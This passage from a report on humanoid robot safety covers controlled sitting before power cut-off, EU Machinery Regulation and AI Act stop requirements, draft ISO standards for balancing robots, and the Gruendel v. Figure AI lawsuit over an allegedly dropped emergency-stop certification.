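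NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", which means that designers can use it in a system with that rating, but the finished robot needs its own assessment. NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how a customer has integrated Halos, and the customer then takes the results to an independent certification agency. This process could save much repeated work on the computer and its operating system. It cannot establish a failure rate for the robot's balance, because the safety island can signal a stop but the legs still have to carry it out.

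### Sitting down before the power goes off

A humanoid that sits or kneels can come much closer to a fail-passive state. Its centre of mass is lower, and its legs and body can rest on a larger area of floor. If the posture is stable without the motors, the supervisor can cut power and the robot will stay where it is.

This would also make the robot's halt a genuine category 1 stop, in which it comes to rest under control, sits down and then loses power. A technician beside it would no longer depend on its balance. If the robot halts and sits within 3 seconds, it needs its balance software only for that time, rather than for the whole ten-minute repair described above.

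But sitting down takes longer than just stopping. If a robot needs 1.1 seconds to halt and another 1.5 to sit, a person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 4.2 metres in that time. The sensors would have to detect the person at least that far away for the robot to be seated before the person reaches it. In a narrow aisle with blind corners, the robot may have to stand still first and sit only if the person stays nearby.

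The supervisor also needs to confirm that the robot has reached the floor before cutting power. Joint angles alone could be misleading if a box has slipped under the robot, so force sensors in the feet and body would be a useful second check. A small error need not be serious, since Digit 5 would release about 63 joules if it lost power with 5 centimetres left to drop, compared with 890 in the fall from standing. The supervisor must also account for the arms, because a raised arm can drop and a gripper can release its load when power is cut.

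If the supervisor leaves the power on, having the robot sit still reduces the danger of a fall, but a faulty command could still move its arms or make it stand up. Another option, mentioned in Agility's McKinsey interview, is to power off only the parts of the robot near people. Cutting power to the arms would stop them from pushing or crushing someone while the legs kept the robot balanced. The arms would have to be low and empty first, since a sudden drop could upset the robot's balance.

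A humanoid robot needs balance to sit down safely, so once its balance policy has failed, it can only fall in the least harmful way. Ding and colleagues point to research on controlled falling, some of it more than twenty years old, but this research mainly aims to limit the damage from a fall, not to provide a certified stop. In a shared workplace, the robot would also need to detect where people are standing and fall away from them.

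## What laws and standards require of a stop function

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a humanoid robot for work in the European Union will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers most machines with powered moving parts, with exceptions such as road vehicles, aircraft and weapons. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay on sale.

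The Regulation sets goals and mostly leaves the technical detail to standards such as ISO 13849 and ISO 13850. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can choose another design but then has to show that it is equally acceptable.

### What the stop has to do

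The Regulation requires an emergency stop on all machines except portable hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines on which the device would not reduce the risk. A humanoid robot's manufacturer could hardly use the second exemption, because a walking robot is less dangerous if someone can stop it.

The device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. For a legged robot, kneeling before the motors lose power would be such a movement. The stop must be available in every operating mode. It must also latch, which means it stays engaged until someone releases the button, and releasing the button must allow a restart but not trigger one.

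After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators unless there is an operational reason to keep the power on, in which case it must monitor and maintain the standstill. The emergency-stop clause does not mention power. A humanoid that uses power to stay balanced after an emergency stop might therefore satisfy the law, even though IEC 60204-1 requires emergency stops to end with the power off. The manufacturer would have to justify departing from the standard.

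Other clauses are harder for a biped to satisfy. Loss of power or of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, and it must be stable enough not to fall over during any action. A humanoid that loses power mid-step could violate all three. These clauses would keep most walking robots off the market if read literally.

But under the Regulation, if current technology cannot meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. For a humanoid, that might mean a backup battery, a support frame or a fence. Until a standard specifies what is close enough, manufacturers and assessors have to judge for themselves.

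### Machines that keep learning

The Regulation requires autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to stay within a defined task and movement space and to be correctable at all times. It also prohibits any machine from changing its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A robot could therefore learn a better way to grip a box, but not reduce the distance at which it stops for people.

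The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety system's decisions and keep the data for a year. A log of safety software versions must be kept for five years.

The storage needed for these records depends on what counts as decision data. If a person-detector makes ten decisions a second and each takes 200 bytes to record, a year of continuous operation produces about 63 gigabytes. Saving a 100-kilobyte camera image with each decision would raise this to about 32 terabytes. The Regulation does not specify whether images must be recorded. Without them, an investigator might learn that the detector reported nobody, but not whether a person was in view.

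The Regulation also provides for a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machines, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, the European farm-machinery industry association. The supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. This usefully supplements an automatic supervisor, but a remote person would usually be too slow to protect someone standing next to the machine.

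### When an outsider has to check the detector

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. According to a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories always need an outside assessment, and two of them involve machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour. The other covers machines with self-evolving safety systems built in, though the outside assessment applies only to those systems.

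The Regulation has 38 numbered definitions, but none for "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn in use, or also a neural network that learned its task in training and no longer changes. The table shows how the narrower reading would apply to a detector that stops a robot when a person approaches.

| Detector | Sold separately | Built in by the robot's manufacturer |
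|---|---|---|
| Continues to learn in use | Outside assessment | Outside assessment of the detector |
| No longer changes after training | Outside assessment, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Manufacturer may assess it |

The broad reading would require outside assessment in all four cases. It seems more sensible for safety, because a fixed network can fail to detect a crouching person just as a changing one can. The narrow reading is also odd because the same fixed detector could need an outside assessment when a supplier sells it but not when the robot's manufacturer builds it.

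### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for robots because switching off the software alone could leave an arm following its last command.

An EU amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It removes AI in machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act, including Article 14. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU says it made the change because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap.

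The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, also apply from 2 August 2028. The requirements for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and some critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. EUROGIP says the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the EU recognises AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on any standards recognised under the AI Act.

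The delay will probably have little effect on the stop button, since the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop from January 2027. It matters more for the detector, because the AI Act also sets requirements for training data, accuracy and robustness. For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without detailed rules on these points.

AI in a product normally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. Under the narrow reading of the undefined term "self-evolving", a fixed detector built in by the robot's manufacturer might therefore be exempt from the new AI requirements as well.

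### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In its 2025 revision, Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete applications and robot cells. The revision states more explicitly how reliable safety functions must be and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also includes guidance, previously published separately, on people working close to robots.

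ISO 10218 does not address the risks that a walking robot creates by moving around, according to BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how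 companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

By mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft under review by the responsible committee (stage 30.20). Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline. That points to publication around July 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The draft still needs wider comment, voting and final approval, so the date could slip.

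Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense while designs change quickly, but an outcome such as "stops without falling" needs a test that specifies the floor, the load, the walking speed and the number of trials. Otherwise, two manufacturers could claim to meet it on very different evidence.

Robot makers are also helping to write the standard. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that the leaders of the US delegation include employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. They know the machines well, but they have a commercial interest in requirements their own robots can meet. At a trade show in 2025, Agility's Melonee Wise said the humanoid industry lacked even a basic emergency button that brings a robot to a stop. Agility had announced its own controlled stop two months earlier, so the criticism also served the company's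 interests.

### General guidance on fail-safe design and AI

IEEE 7009-2024 is a voluntary standard for fail-safe design in all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It calls for developers to build in mechanisms for failing safely and sets out procedures for measuring and testing how well a system does so, on a scale from weak to strong. A graded scale suits humanoids better than a yes or no, since a robot that kneels before losing power is safer than one that collapses, even if neither is perfect. But the standard is too general to set an acceptable number of falls per thousand stops for a particular robot.

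ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, deals with AI inside safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can apply existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence.
- Class III: no known set of methods provides the necessary evidence.

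The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that a conventional safety function supervises. A neural network that determines when a robot must stop for a person is in the first group. A network that only plans the robot's route, with a certified scanner able to stop the robot, is in the second and is much easier to justify. The report contains guidance but no mandatory requirements, so a manufacturer cannot obtain a certificate simply by citing it.

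### China's proposed humanoid standards

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, open for public comment until 9 December. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the ethics standard would require a one-touch control that ends the robot's emotional mode. This control is not an emergency stop, because the robot could keep moving after its emotional mode ends.

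The other eight standards cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, data recording and management of the whole machine. Stan does not mention a requirement to halt the robot's movement. If the package contains one, it would probably be in the mechanical safety rules, and it would still be a proposal.

### Applying the rules to one humanoid

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a humanoid robot to work unfenced in a European warehouse. A fixed neural network watches the camera images and tells a safety controller to stop the robot when a person comes too close. The table compares the main obligations with the evidence the manufacturer could provide today.

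| Obligation | Can the manufacturer show it today? |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop that latches and works in every mode | Yes, for the button and stop circuit |
| Detector cannot change its own safety settings | Yes, by locking the network and checking its version |
| Records of decisions and software versions | Yes, though the required content is unclear |
| Faulty camera leads to a stop | Mostly, for blank, frozen or missing images |
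| Lost radio contact creates no hazard | Partly; no agreed number of trials for a biped |
| Detector recognises people reliably | No agreed test |
| Stopping creates no additional risk | No agreed test for a biped |

The Regulation also requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. This works well for a light curtain, because a failed beam stops the machine just as a blocked one does. But a neural network that mistakes a person for a stack of boxes gives no sign of failure that could trigger a stop.

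Testers can check a light curtain with a standard rod. If the curtain is supposed to detect objects 30 millimetres across, a rod of that diameter must trigger it anywhere in the protected area. No single object is enough to test a network that has to recognise people, because the network's performance may depend on their posture and clothing, the lighting, and how much of the body is visible.

Even 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would provide little evidence about someone kneeling behind a pallet if everyone in the test stood upright in good light. An agreed test would have to specify the mix of situations as well as the number of encounters.

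It would also have to match the robot's stopping time. A detector that recognises people reliably at 3 metres would be good enough for some machines, but not for the humanoid in the earlier example, which needs 4.2 metres of warning to halt and sit.

For now, the easiest solution is to keep the humanoid well back from a light curtain, which has an established test, and use the neural network as an additional safeguard. The humanoid then loses its main commercial advantage, which is that it can share a workspace with people.

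### *Gruendel v. Figure AI*

A lawsuit against the US humanoid robot maker Figure AI raises the question of who inside a company can decide to drop a safety measure. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. He says the company had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

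The complaint also alleges that Figure dropped certification of the robot's emergency stop, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. It alleges that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance, and that employees stood near the robots without reliable emergency-stop controls. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Gruendel had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

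Figure disputes this account. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the allegations falsehoods that Figure would discredit in court. Bloomberg Law and Ngo reported the case within three days of the filing, before any court had examined the evidence, so their reports document the allegations without establishing that they are true. They also don't cover later developments in the case.

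Even if Figure did drop the certification, the robot may still have had an emergency stop. Certification would have meant that someone checked the stop against a standard. Without it, users would have had to rely more on the company's own tests.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer selling in the EU could not remove a required emergency stop because of its appearance or cost. The manufacturer could still decide against independent certification if it could show that the stop met the requirements, because emergency-stop devices are not among the categories that always need an outside assessment. In the United States, no federal agency approves a humanoid's emergency stop before sale.

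The lawsuit also may not settle whether the robot's emergency stop was reliable, because a court could decide whether Figure had a lawful reason to dismiss Gruendel without ruling on the stop.
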